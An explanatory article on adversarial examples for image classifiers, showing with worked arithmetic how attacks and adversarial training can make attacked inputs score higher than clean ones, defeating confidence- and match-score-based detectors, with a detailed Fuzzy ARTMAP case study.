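# When adversarial inputs score higher than clean ones: confidence, match scores and adversarial detection

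## Scores, thresholds and adversarial inputs

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It usually also produces a score, which people take as a sign of how certain the label is or how well the input fits what the model has stored. Some detectors of adversarial inputs (inputs that someone has altered to make the model err) use only this score and reject any input that scores low. This takes little extra computation because the model already produces the score. However, it works only if altered inputs score lower than unaltered ones, and in some models they score higher. Training on attacked inputs, a standard defence, can cause this, and so can a strong attack on an ordinary deep network without such training.

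### Adversarial inputs and how attackers make them

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the second one "gibbon". Its confidence was 57.7% in "panda" before the change and 99.3% in "gibbon" after it, according to the caption of a reprint in the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*.

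The 0.007 is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the most the attacker may change any one pixel value. Other budgets limit the number of changed pixels or the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses Euclidean distance. A clean input is one that nobody has altered to mislead the model. The alteration need not be invisible, although people often assume it must be, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which produces changes anyone can see.

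Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a small change can matter. If the model has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, then nudging every input by ε in the direction of its weight moves the output by ε*mn*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so nudging each by 0.007 moves the output by about 1,050 times the average weight size. They argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

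To find the right direction for each pixel, an attacker uses the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label little probability. One step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss is the fast gradient sign method, which produced the gibbon. Most later work uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in place of the single large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the step as

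$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after *t* steps, *y* its correct label, θ the model's weights, *L* the loss and α the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises, and sgn keeps the direction and drops the magnitude. The projection Π moves any pixel that has left the allowed set *S* back to its edge. Take a pixel value of 0.500, a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) and steps a quarter of that size. Four steps upwards bring the pixel to 0.531. A fifth would bring it to 0.539, and the projection returns it to 0.531. Because the attack recomputes the gradient after every step, a pixel that first went up may later come down, and that freedom makes the many-step attack stronger than the one-step attack.

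Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around the same image, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This is the main reason PGD became the standard test.

### Adversarial training

The same paper casts the defence as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

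The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding, for a given image *x*, the perturbation δ within the budget that gives the highest loss. PGD finds an approximate answer. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it minimizes the average of these worst-case losses over images drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, each training step runs the attack on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels. With a ten-step attack, this takes roughly eleven times as much computation as a normal step, so it is tempting to train against a weaker attack.

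On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the model that Mądry and colleagues trained this way still classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. That was a large advance, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded, which is one reason to want a detector even alongside an adversarially trained model. The training objective contains only the loss on attacked inputs. It has no term comparing the scores of attacked and clean inputs, so their order after training is a by-product.

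### What the score measures

The last layer of a deep classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose an image of a panda gets logits of 2.0 for panda, 1.0 for gibbon and 0.1 for dog. The exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1.1, and the probabilities are about 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The confidence is the largest probability, 0.659.

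If an attack raises the gibbon logit from 1.0 to 4.0 and leaves the others unchanged, the probabilities become 0.117, 0.865 and 0.018. The true-class (panda) probability falls from 0.659 to 0.117, while the confidence rises from 0.659 to 0.865. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the true-class probability, rises from 0.42 to 2.14. PGD increases this loss, so it lowers the true-class probability directly and changes the confidence only as a side effect.

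Confidence in the correct class is easily confused with confidence in the class the model predicts. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the fast gradient sign method as raising the loss and so "reducing classification confidence". The method reduces confidence in the correct class, but not necessarily in the predicted class.

Prototype models store patterns during training and select one of them to classify each input. Fuzzy ARTMAP, a prototype model from the adaptive resonance family, bases each prediction on a single winning category (*A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, 2019). Its match score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the input fits that category perfectly. Softmax probabilities must sum to one, so even a nonsense input leaves some class with a sizeable share. A match score concerns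 only one category, so an input unlike any stored pattern can score low against all of them. Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) note in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* that this naturally suggests rejecting inputs with a poor match.

### From a score to a detector

Such a rule needs only a threshold. In the general form given in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025), a function *g* assigns the input a score, and the detector flags the input when the score falls below the threshold τ. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) gives the same form for methods that detect inputs unlike the training data.

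To set τ, the defender might collect 1,000 clean inputs that the model did not train on, sort them by score, and place the threshold just above the 50th lowest. The detector then keeps 95% of clean inputs and rejects 5% as false alarms. The calibration uses no adversarial inputs, so the defender does not have to guess the attack in advance. But the defender has to assume that adversarial inputs fall below τ, because the calibration cannot test this.

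The usual check on that assumption is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random clean input scores higher than a random adversarial one. Suppose three clean inputs score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three adversarial inputs score 0.90, 0.55 and 0.40. The clean input scores higher in three of the nine pairs for 0.95, two for 0.80 and two for 0.60, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A score that carried no information would give 0.5. If the adversarial scores were instead 0.99, 0.85 and 0.70, the clean input would score higher in two pairs for 0.95, one for 0.80 and none for 0.60, and the AUROC would drop to 3/9, or 0.33. An AUROC below 0.5 means that adversarial inputs tend to score higher than clean ones, the reverse of what the detector assumes.

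The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but a less direct measure of how any one of them behaves. In the first example, a threshold of 0.58 keeps every clean input and rejects two of the three adversarial ones. A threshold of 0.92 rejects all three adversarial inputs, but also two of the three clean ones.

### Where the assumption came from

The idea that a low score reveals a bad input grew out of work on detecting classifiers' ordinary mistakes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016; ICLR 2017), Hendrycks and Gimpel compared a model's softmax confidence on test images it classified correctly with its confidence on those it got wrong. The AUROC for separating the two groups was 0.97 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on the harder CIFAR-100.

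"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" uses a classifier's confidence to rank inputs, not as the probability that a prediction is correct. Wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 80%, and a digit classifier gave random noise 91%. But correct predictions tended to score higher than wrong ones, and normal test images tended to score higher than images of other kinds. The experiments did not include adversarial inputs, and a footnote refers the reader to a separate paper for them.

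That companion paper, *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), also by Hendrycks and Gimpel, applies the score to adversarial images. They argue that an image is often easy to detect if the attacker stops changing it once the wrong class reaches a probability of about 50%, because clean images tend to score higher than that. Detection therefore depends on where the attacker stops, and Hendrycks and Gimpel concede that such measures "can be gamed", although in their experiments the attacker had to alter the image more to do it. In *AEGIS* (2026), Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet write that the early confidence-based detectors as a group relied on the assumption that perturbations reduce confidence, and they name the same weakness.

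### Attacked or wrong

Detecting attacked inputs is a different task from detecting wrong predictions. If the model gets a clean photograph wrong, an attack detector should pass it and an error detector should flag it. If the model still gets an attacked photograph right, the attack detector should flag it and the error detector should pass it. Such failed attacks are rare against an undefended model, which has had only ordinary training on clean inputs. They are common after adversarial training, and make up nearly half of all attacked images at the 46% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reached. Anyone who tests a detector on an adversarially trained model therefore has to specify whether failed attacks count.

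In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested how well softmax confidence detects both misclassifications and adversarial images, using the same fourteen publicly released CIFAR-10 classifiers. On clean images, confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.92, much as Hendrycks and Gimpel had found in 2016. For separating clean from PGD-attacked images, the AUROC was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, an attacked image outscored a clean one in about 98 random pairs out of 100. When Kalita and Singh mixed clean images with images attacked at 2/255, the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was only 0.32.

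The attack in that test did not take any detector into account. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector and aims to fool both the detector and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner distinguish an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows all its parameters, and an intermediate one who knows how the defender trained it but has no access to the trained detector. They examined ten published detection methods and defeated each with an attack designed for it. A confidence threshold takes little design to defeat, because the attacker can keep taking steps after the label changes until the confidence exceeds τ. Ordinary PGD with a fixed number of steps often does this without being aimed at the threshold.

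In a score reversal, adversarial inputs score higher on average than clean ones, so a detector that rejects low scores tends to reject clean inputs rather than adversarial ones. The attack alone can cause a reversal, as in the classifiers that Kalita and Singh tested. Training can also cause one. Cairns and colleagues found that adversarial inputs to Fuzzy ARTMAP had higher match scores than clean ones only after adversarial training.

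## Match scores that reverse after training: the Fuzzy ARTMAP case

In May 2026, Cairns and colleagues reported the reversal on USPS, a dataset of 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits. In the undefended model, clean inputs had an average match score of 0.997 and adversarial inputs 0.987. After selective adversarial training, which updates the model only on attacked inputs it gets wrong, clean inputs averaged 0.968 and adversarial inputs 0.983. A detector that rejects inputs with low match scores had an AUROC of 0.72 before this training and 0.38 after.

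Both average match scores fell after training, the adversarial average by 0.004 and the clean average by 0.029. On average, clean inputs had scored 0.010 higher than adversarial ones before training, and they scored 0.015 lower afterward. An explanation therefore has to account mainly for why the clean inputs fit less well. Fuzzy ARTMAP is simple enough that one can trace such a loss of fit through the arithmetic.

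### Categories as boxes

Fuzzy ARTMAP keeps a list of categories, each with a class label. A category is a box in the space of inputs, with a lowest and a highest value for each pixel. The boxes come from an earlier model for unlabelled data, described in *Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991), and ARTMAP models add the labels. The original architecture clusters the labels with a second network, but *Deep ARTMAP* (Melton, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2025) notes that a simplified version can use ordinary class labels directly.

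The model uses complement coding, which turns an input *x* of *d* values between 0 and 1 into a list twice as long, *I* = (*x*, 1 − *x*). The entries of *I* always add up to *d*, so a bright image and a dark one have the same total. The model stores each category's box in the same form, as weights *w* = (*u*, 1 − *v*), where *u* holds the box's lowest value for each pixel and *v* the highest.

The following invented example has two pixels and three categories. The class 1 category is the single point (0.50, 0.50). The class 2 category is the box [0.59, 0.65] × [0.35, 0.41], and the class 3 category is the box [0.38, 0.45] × [0.55, 0.62]. The weights of the class 2 box are (0.59, 0.35, 0.35, 0.59), which are its two lower edges followed by 1 minus each of its upper edges (1 − 0.65 and 1 − 0.41).

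The model computes two numbers for each category *j*, the match and the choice value:

$$M_j = \frac{|I \wedge w_j|}{d} \qquad\qquad T_j = \frac{|I \wedge w_j|}{\alpha + |w_j|}$$

The symbol ∧ means taking the smaller of the two values in each position, the bars mean summing the entries, and α is a small positive constant, set to 0.001 in both the USPS experiments and the illustration. The category with the highest choice value wins, and its label becomes the prediction. The match score is the winning category's match.

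The numerator that the two formulas share has a simple geometric meaning. It equals *d* minus the total side length of the smallest box that would enclose both the category and the input. The match therefore measures how large the category would be if it learned the input, as *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* explains. For an input that already lies inside the box, the enclosing box is the category itself, and the match is

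$$M_j = 1 - \frac{\text{total side length of the box}}{d}$$

Every input inside a box has this same match, wherever it lies. The match is low for a wide box and 1 for a box that is a single point.

The choice value behaves differently because its denominator shrinks as the box widens. An input inside a box gets a choice value just under 1, however wide the box is. The box's width therefore hardly affects whether it wins that input, but fully determines the input's match score if it wins.

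In the illustration, the clean input (0.50, 0.50) has choice values of 0.9995 for class 1, 0.904 for class 2 and 0.946 for class 3. Class 1 wins with a match score of 1.00. An attacker then moves each pixel by 0.10, to (0.60, 0.40). This point lies inside the class 2 box, whose side lengths add up to 0.12. Class 2 wins with a choice value of 0.9995 against 0.900 for class 1, and the match score is 1 − 0.12/2, or 0.94. The prediction is wrong, but the match score is lower than the clean input's, so a threshold of 0.97 would reject the attack. The undefended model behaves similarly on USPS, with a smaller gap between clean and adversarial scores.

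### How a box learns

During training, the model checks each winner against a second standard, the vigilance ρ. If the match is at least ρ, the category may learn the input. If not, the model sets that category aside and tries the one with the next highest choice value. When no category passes, the model creates a new one whose box is a single point, the input itself, so its match is 1.

A category that passes learns by the rule

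$$w_j^{\text{new}} = I \wedge w_j^{\text{old}}$$

Weights can only decrease under this rule, and lower weights mean a larger box. The new box is the smallest one that contains both the old box and the input. (The appendix to Cairns and colleagues describes the update as shrinking the box towards the sample, but the weights shrink while the box of pixel values grows.) This is fast learning, because one presentation completes the update. Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds (1995) instead used gradual updates to make Fuzzy ARTMAP estimate probabilities.

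Vigilance also limits how large a box can grow. Since the match after learning must be at least ρ, the total side length cannot exceed *d*(1 − ρ). USPS images have 256 pixels and the defended models used a vigilance of 0.9, so the limit was 25.6, or an average of 0.1 per pixel.

The model uses labels through match tracking. If the winner passes the vigilance check but has the wrong label, the model raises the vigilance for this one input just enough to reject that winner, and the search continues. According to the abstract of *Fuzzy ARTMAP*, which introduced the model, this is the smallest increase that corrects the error, and it is meant to reach the required accuracy with as few categories as possible. The category that finally learns the input must therefore match it better than the wrong winner did.

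Cairns and colleagues ran all of this as a stream, so the model processed each training image once and then discarded it. It therefore cannot offset the effect of an attacked image by going back to clean ones many times, as a deep network can, and its boxes never shrink.

### Attacks on the model and training against them

PGD needs a gradient, but a winner-take-all rule doesn't provide a useful one because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the winner unchanged. Cairns and colleagues therefore designed an attack called WB-Softmax, which applies a softmax to the choice values of all categories and sums the results within each class. The attack uses these sums as class probabilities in the usual loss. The model itself still predicts with the winner-take-all rule.

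Choice values tend to lie close together, so the attack first divides them by a temperature of 0.01 to spread them out. For the clean input in the illustration, which has three choice values, this gives class 1 a share of 0.995. Without the division, class 1 would receive 0.35 and the other two classes nearly as much. On USPS, with a budget of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, twenty steps of this attack succeeded on 99.4% of 500 images that the undefended model had classified correctly.

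The attack's loss includes choice values but not match scores, so the attack is not optimized to pass a match threshold. But raising a wrong category's choice value tends to move the input towards that category's box, and all inputs inside a box get the same match score from it. This is probably why adversarial inputs had match scores as high as 0.987 in the undefended model.

A defender can generate the attacked images for training offline or online. Offline, the model first learns all the clean images, and the attacker then attacks that fixed model. Online, the model learns one clean image, and the attacker immediately attacks the current model with an altered copy of it before the model learns the next. Offline attacks become outdated as the model's boxes change. An offline model that learned from every attacked image did worse than the undefended model on USPS under the WB-Softmax attack,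 although it did better under attacks from a separate convolutional network.

The defender also has to decide which attacked images to learn from. Standard training uses all of them, while selective training uses only those that the current model misclassifies. Selective training is meant to save memory and computation, since every category uses both and adversarial training roughly doubles the number of categories. In a two-stage variant, the model trains selectively, first with budgets between 0.05 and 0.15, then with budgets between 0.15 and 0.35.

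Selective training alone was a weak defence. On USPS, its online version raised accuracy at a budget of 0.30 from 0.5% to only 2.6%, while standard online training reached 10.6%. These accuracies are measured on test images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The table gives this accuracy averaged over budgets from 0.05 to 0.35 for USPS and three larger datasets: MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and EMNIST-Letters.

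| Dataset | Undefended | Standard online | Selective online | Two-stage selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 21.7% | 25.9% | 24.7% | 28.2% |
| MNIST | 61.5% | 51.2% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 34.0% | 34.8% | 41.3% |
| EMNIST-Letters | 37.1% | 26.9% | 25.8% | 39.8% |

On MNIST and EMNIST-Letters, selective online training made the model easier to attack than using no defence. Only the two-stage version improved on the undefended model in every case. A defender using the single-stage version on USPS would have gained about two percentage points at the budget of 0.30, but could have lost a working, if mediocre, detector.

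### How clean inputs lose their lead

The illustration shows how selective training can reverse the scores. Suppose the vigilance is 0.85 and training produces two attacked versions of the class 1 image, first (0.55, 0.45) and then (0.47, 0.53).

Class 2 wins the first of these, with a choice value of 0.957 against 0.950 for class 1. The prediction is wrong, so selective training uses the input. Class 2 has a match score of 0.90, and match tracking raises the vigilance to just above that. Class 1 comes next and passes with a match score of 0.95. It absorbs the input by stretching its box from a single point to [0.50, 0.55] × [0.45, 0.50].

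Class 3 wins the second attacked input, with a choice value of 0.978 against 0.968 for class 1. Its match is 0.91, and the vigilance rises to just above that. Class 1 has a match of 0.92 and passes narrowly. The class 1 box is now [0.47, 0.55] × [0.45, 0.53], with a total side length of 0.16, so every input inside it has a match of 1 − 0.16/2, or 0.92.

| Input (true class 1) | Winner and match before training | Winner and match after training |
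|---|---|---|
| Clean, (0.50, 0.50) | Class 1, 1.00 | Class 1, 0.92 |
| Attacked, not used in training, (0.60, 0.40) | Class 2, 0.94 | Class 2, 0.94 |
| Attacked, absorbed, (0.55, 0.45) | Class 2, 0.90 | Class 1, 0.92 |
| Attacked, absorbed, (0.47, 0.53) | Class 3, 0.91 | Class 1, 0.92 |

The clean input has not moved and its label is still correct, but its score has fallen from 1.00 to 0.92 because the box around it is wider. The attack at (0.60, 0.40) still succeeds. Its score is still 0.94 because the class 2 box has not changed, so it now scores higher than the clean input. A threshold of 0.93 would reject the clean input and accept the attack.

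After training, class 1 wins both attacked inputs that it learned, and their match scores are higher. Match tracking makes this rise likely because the category that learns an input must match it better than the wrong winner did. The input's score is therefore higher right after the update, though later stretching of the category can reduce some of that gain.

USPS images have 256 pixels, so a match of 0.997 means that the box enclosing the category and the input has a total side length of about 0.8. At a match of 0.968, the total is about 8.2, roughly ten times as much. For adversarial inputs, the total went from about 3.3 to 4.4. These figures follow from the published averages because the match depends only on the size of the enclosing box.

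### New categories

The model can learn an attacked input either by absorbing it into an existing category or by creating a new one. If the class 1 category had matched (0.47, 0.53) at 0.90 instead of 0.92, its match would have fallen below the raised vigilance, and the model would have created a second class 1 category at that point. The attacked input would then have had a match of 1.

A new category of this kind raises the scores of attacked inputs at or near its point and cannot lower any input's match score. The weights of a single-point category sum to *d*, the largest possible value for a category that has learned something, so its choice value has the largest possible denominator. It can therefore win an input from another category only if its numerator, and hence its match, is at least as high. So the fall in the clean average must come from boxes that stretched. Some of these may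 have begun as a single attacked image and later absorbed other inputs.

It is harder to say how much stretching took place on USPS. The undefended model had 6,058 categories for 7,291 training images, so most categories held only one image or a few. After selective training there were 11,434. Since the algorithm generates one attacked copy per training image, at least 5,376 of at most 7,291 attacked images seem to have led to new categories, leaving fewer than 2,000 that existing categories could have absorbed. The clean average would fall by 0.029, to 0.968, if three clean images in ten sat in boxes stretched to the limit, with a match of 0.90, and the rest stayed at 0.997. Three in ten is about 2,200 training images. It is possible for so few absorptions to affect that many, since one stretched box can hold several images, but only just. In online training, a category that starts from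 an attacked image can also absorb a later clean one, which would leave the clean image in a wide box. Cairns and colleagues do not separate these routes, and attribute the reversal to a mixture of selective updates, new categories and changes in which category wins.

### What the lemma and the proposition establish

The paper supports its account with two formal results. Lemma 1 concerns an attacked input that a category of the correct class absorbs, and it states that the input matches that category exactly as well after the update as before. The proof takes one line:

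$$I \wedge w^{\text{new}} = I \wedge (I \wedge w^{\text{old}}) = I \wedge w^{\text{old}}$$

Taking the minimum with *I* a second time changes nothing. In the illustration, (0.55, 0.45) matches class 1 at 0.95 both before and after class 1 absorbs it.

The lemma covers only one input, one category and one update, so later updates can still lower an input's match. When class 1 goes on to absorb (0.47, 0.53), for example, the match of (0.55, 0.45) drops to 0.92. The proof doesn't depend on the input being adversarial, so a clean input also keeps its match when a category absorbs it. The difference between the two groups must arise later, when a box that fitted a clean image tightly stretches to take in an attacked one. The lemma guarantees that the attacked image's match does not fall in that step, but the match of the clean image already in the box may fall.

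Proposition 1 is the broader claim that, after selective training, a misclassified input can have a higher match with one category than a correctly classified input has with another. A higher match therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a prediction is more likely to be right.

In the appendix, Cairns and colleagues call their proof constructive, but they assert that such cases can arise without giving an example. The illustration above gives one. After training, (0.60, 0.40) has a match of 0.94 and the wrong label, while (0.50, 0.50) has a match of 0.92 and the right label. Both scores are matches to the winning category, which a detector would use. The proposition requires slightly less, since it allows a match to any category.

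The proposition is true, but it explains less than its place in the argument suggests, because an adversarial input can outscore a clean one even without adversarial training. In the illustration without adversarial training, a clean class 3 input at (0.40, 0.60) lies inside its own box and has a match of 0.93 with the right label, while the attacked input at (0.60, 0.40) scores 0.94 with the wrong one. On USPS, the undefended model's AUROC of 0.72 means that adversarial inputs outscored clean ones in roughly 28 pairs out of 100. Adversarial training changed how common such pairs were, which a proof that they can exist does not explain. The only evidence that the averages reverse is the USPS measurement.

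### One measurement on one dataset

The evidence for this reversal is limited. The paper covers four datasets but reports match scores before and after training only for USPS. Cairns and colleagues also write that adversarial inputs can score higher "in some regimes", but they don't specify which ones. They report accuracy as a mean and spread over three random seeds, but give no spread for the four match averages or the two AUROC values. Ordinary variation between runs may not explain an AUROC of 0.38, which is well below 0.5, but this can't be checked from the published numbers.

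The paper also omits several details needed to repeat the experiment. It gives no perturbation budget for the match scores, although its attacks range from 0.05 to 0.35. It calls the training selective but does not specify whether the attacks were offline or online, or whether the training had one stage or two. It also does not specify whether the adversarial average includes failed attacks, which the model still classifies correctly. Few attacks would fail at a budget of 0.30, but many could at 0.05. After training, a failed attack could easily score high by being close to a category that began as a similar attacked image.

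The paper also does not specify whether the clean images came from the training set or the test set. An average match score of 0.997 would be easy to explain for training images, because each lies inside the box that absorbed it, and most boxes in the undefended model held so few images that they were nearly points. For test images, it would mean that a box enclosing both the new digit and its winning category had an average side of only 0.003 per pixel. Two people's handwriting is rarely that similar, even in small images. If the averages come from training images, the size of the drop may not carry over to the unfamiliar images that a detector would process in use.

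The direction of the change is still plausible. Fuzzy ARTMAP's category boxes can only grow, and under the standard learning rule alone, growing to absorb attacked inputs can lower the scores of clean ones. Deep networks have no such boxes, so a reversal there would need a different explanation.

The finding is also recent within this line of work. The poster *Robustness of Fuzzy ARTMAP to Adversarial Attacks and Progressive Adversarial Training* (April 2026) summarizes an earlier version that covered three datasets, and its abstract does not mention match scores. Cairns and colleagues list the reversal analysis among their additions for the longer paper.

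### Loss of separation between classes

The earlier abstract does report that the training makes categories of different classes overlap more, an effect Cairns and colleagues call separation collapse. For each pair of categories with different labels, they divide the overlap by the size of the smaller category and subtract the result from 1. The lowest value over all pairs is the minimum separation. On USPS, it fell by 78% after selective training, from 0.036 to 0.008, while a measure of how compact each class is barely changed, from 0.994 to 0.998.

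This calculation uses boxes that run from a category's weights up to 1 in the complement-coded space, so even two categories of one image each overlap. For such a pair, the separation is the average difference per pixel between the two images. A value of 0.008 then corresponds to two images with different labels that differ by less than 1% per pixel on average. Adversarial training can be expected to produce pairs like this, because the attacker moves an image towards another class and the defender then stores it under its original label.

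Cairns and colleagues interpret the drop in minimum separation as categories encroaching on one another as they absorb attacked inputs. That may be right, but the minimum depends on a single pair of categories, and the number of pairs more than tripled when the number of categories nearly doubled. New categories could lower the minimum without any box stretching. Scores can also reverse without separation collapsing. In the two-pixel illustration, they reverse while the minimum separation rises from 0.050 to 0.084.

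They also tried to prevent the collapse directly with a separation-aware rule. Before a category absorbs an attacked input, the rule computes how much the stretched box would overlap with categories of other classes. If the overlap exceeds a limit, the model creates a new category instead. According to the poster's abstract, the rule improves robustness at high budgets. In the longer paper, it reaches 9.7% accuracy on USPS at a budget of 0.30, well above the 2.6% of selective online training but no better than the 10.6% of standard online training.

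This happened because the rule rejected every absorption at every limit from 0.001 to 0.1. Each attacked image therefore became its own category, and Cairns and colleagues describe the same process in standard online training on USPS. That training produced about 13,000 categories, close to the total of 6,000 for the clean images plus one for each of the 7,291 attacked images. With a limit of 0.5, the rule allowed about 23% of absorptions, and accuracy at a budget of 0.30 fell to 0.1%. With the check effectively off, about 83% were allowed and accuracy was 1.8%.

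Measuring match scores after standard online training would help test the explanation of the reversal, because boxes around clean images hardly ever absorb attacked inputs under that method. If such absorption widened the boxes, clean match scores should fall less than they do after selective training. If they fall there as well, the likelier cause is clean images joining categories that began as attacked ones. The paper gives match scores only for the undefended model and after selective training, so its results don't show which happened on USPS.

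## How an attack moves a classifier's confidence

Fuzzy ARTMAP's match scores reversed only after adversarial training, but an ordinary attack can cause the same reversal in an undefended deep network. Confidence falls as the attacked image approaches the boundary between two classes, where both have the same probability, and rises again as the image moves further into the wrong class. How far the attack moves the image past the boundary determines whether it scores lower or higher than the clean one.

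### Two classes and one margin

A model with two classes makes the arithmetic simple, because softmax confidence then depends only on the difference between the two logits. Let *m* be the clean margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the other's, and let *c* be the amount by which an attack reduces it. The confidence after the attack is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-|m - c|}}$$

The label flips when *c* exceeds *m*. The wrong class then leads by *c* − *m*. When this lead exceeds *m*, that is, when *c* exceeds 2*m*, the classifier is more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the clean answer. The table works through an invented example with *m* = 3.

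| Shift *c* | Margin after the attack | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Correct | 0.953 |
| 2 | 1 | Correct | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0 | Tie | 0.500 |
| 4 | −1 | Wrong | 0.731 |
| 6 | −3 | Wrong | 0.953 |
| 8 | −5 | Wrong | 0.993 |

A detector that rejects low confidence can catch a successful attack on this image only if the shift is between 3 and 6. With a threshold of 0.90, which corresponds to a lead of about 2.2, it catches only shifts from 3 to about 5.2. Raising the threshold widens this range, but above 0.953 the detector rejects the clean image too. So a detector that accepts the clean image can catch a successful attack only if the shift is between *m* and 2*m*.

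With more classes, the remaining logits also matter, so 2*m* is only a rule of thumb. It holds for the earlier panda example. The clean margin over gibbon was 1.0, the attack raised the gibbon logit by 3.0, which is more than twice that margin, and the confidence rose from 0.659 to 0.865.

If the network were exactly linear, the shift would grow in proportion to the perturbation budget. An attack with more than twice the smallest budget that flips an image's label would then always produce a wrong answer more confident than the clean one. Real networks are only roughly linear, but Kalita and Singh's measurements are consistent with this, since AUROC fell as the budget grew. Training can change both *m* and *c*. A model that resists attacks should have a smaller *c* at a given budget, but if its clean margins are also smaller, the condition alone doesn't determine which inputs score higher.

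Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured how far an ordinary attack moves a classifier's confidence. They trained undefended networks on four image datasets and attacked the test images with 80 steps of PGD. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for the other datasets, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

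| Dataset | Mean confidence, clean | Mean confidence, attacked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.358 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.999 | 0.010 |

A threshold that kept 95% of clean images also kept 99.2% of the attacked MNIST digits and, to three decimal places, all of the attacked images in the other datasets. The attack budget of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, so these attacks could easily go past 2*m*. The effect was weakest on MNIST, perhaps because clean digits have large margins.

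Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of ReLU networks, the common kind built from piecewise linear units, generally doesn't drop when an input no longer resembles anything in the training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the multiplier, and for almost every input the confidence approaches 1. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded, and adversarial images stay close to real ones anyway. But it rules out a general tendency for confidence to fall with distance from the data. Radial basis function networks, which respond to an input according to its distance from stored training points, do have that tendency. Far from those points, their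 confidence becomes nearly uniform over the classes.

### Where attacks stop

An attack's stopping rule largely determines how far past the decision boundary it goes. Minimum-distortion attacks look for the smallest change that produces an error, so they end just across the boundary. DeepFool, for example, approximates the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes.

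The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the squared distance from the original image plus a weighted loss. For a target class *t* and logits *g*, that loss is

$$\max\left\{\max_{i \neq t} g_i(x') - g_t(x'),\ -K\right\}$$

The first term is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. The loss stops falling once the target leads by *K*. With *K* = 0, moving past the decision boundary does not lower the loss further. With *K* = 5, the loss keeps falling until the target leads by 5, which is a confidence of 0.993 in the two-class case. An attacker can therefore set the required confidence in advance by choosing *K*.

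PGD with a fixed budget tends to keep pushing the image further from the decision boundary after the label flips, because the usual loss keeps rising as the true-class probability approaches zero. This continues until the steps run out or the budget allows no further movement.

The way an attack moves confidence affects how well a detector works, as a comparison on CIFAR-10 shows. In *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021) tested a method by Kwon and colleagues that thresholds the gap between the two highest class scores. They fitted the threshold separately for each attack, using equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would be right half the time. Across three networks, the method correctly identified about 97% of images as clean or attacked for the boundary attack, which uses only predicted labels and searches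 for a small change. Its accuracy was 90–94% for Carlini–Wagner and 82–85% for BIM, a close relative of PGD that ran for 100 steps. Accuracy was lowest, at 70–73%, for the one-step fast gradient sign method, but about 40% of those attacks had failed to change a correct label.

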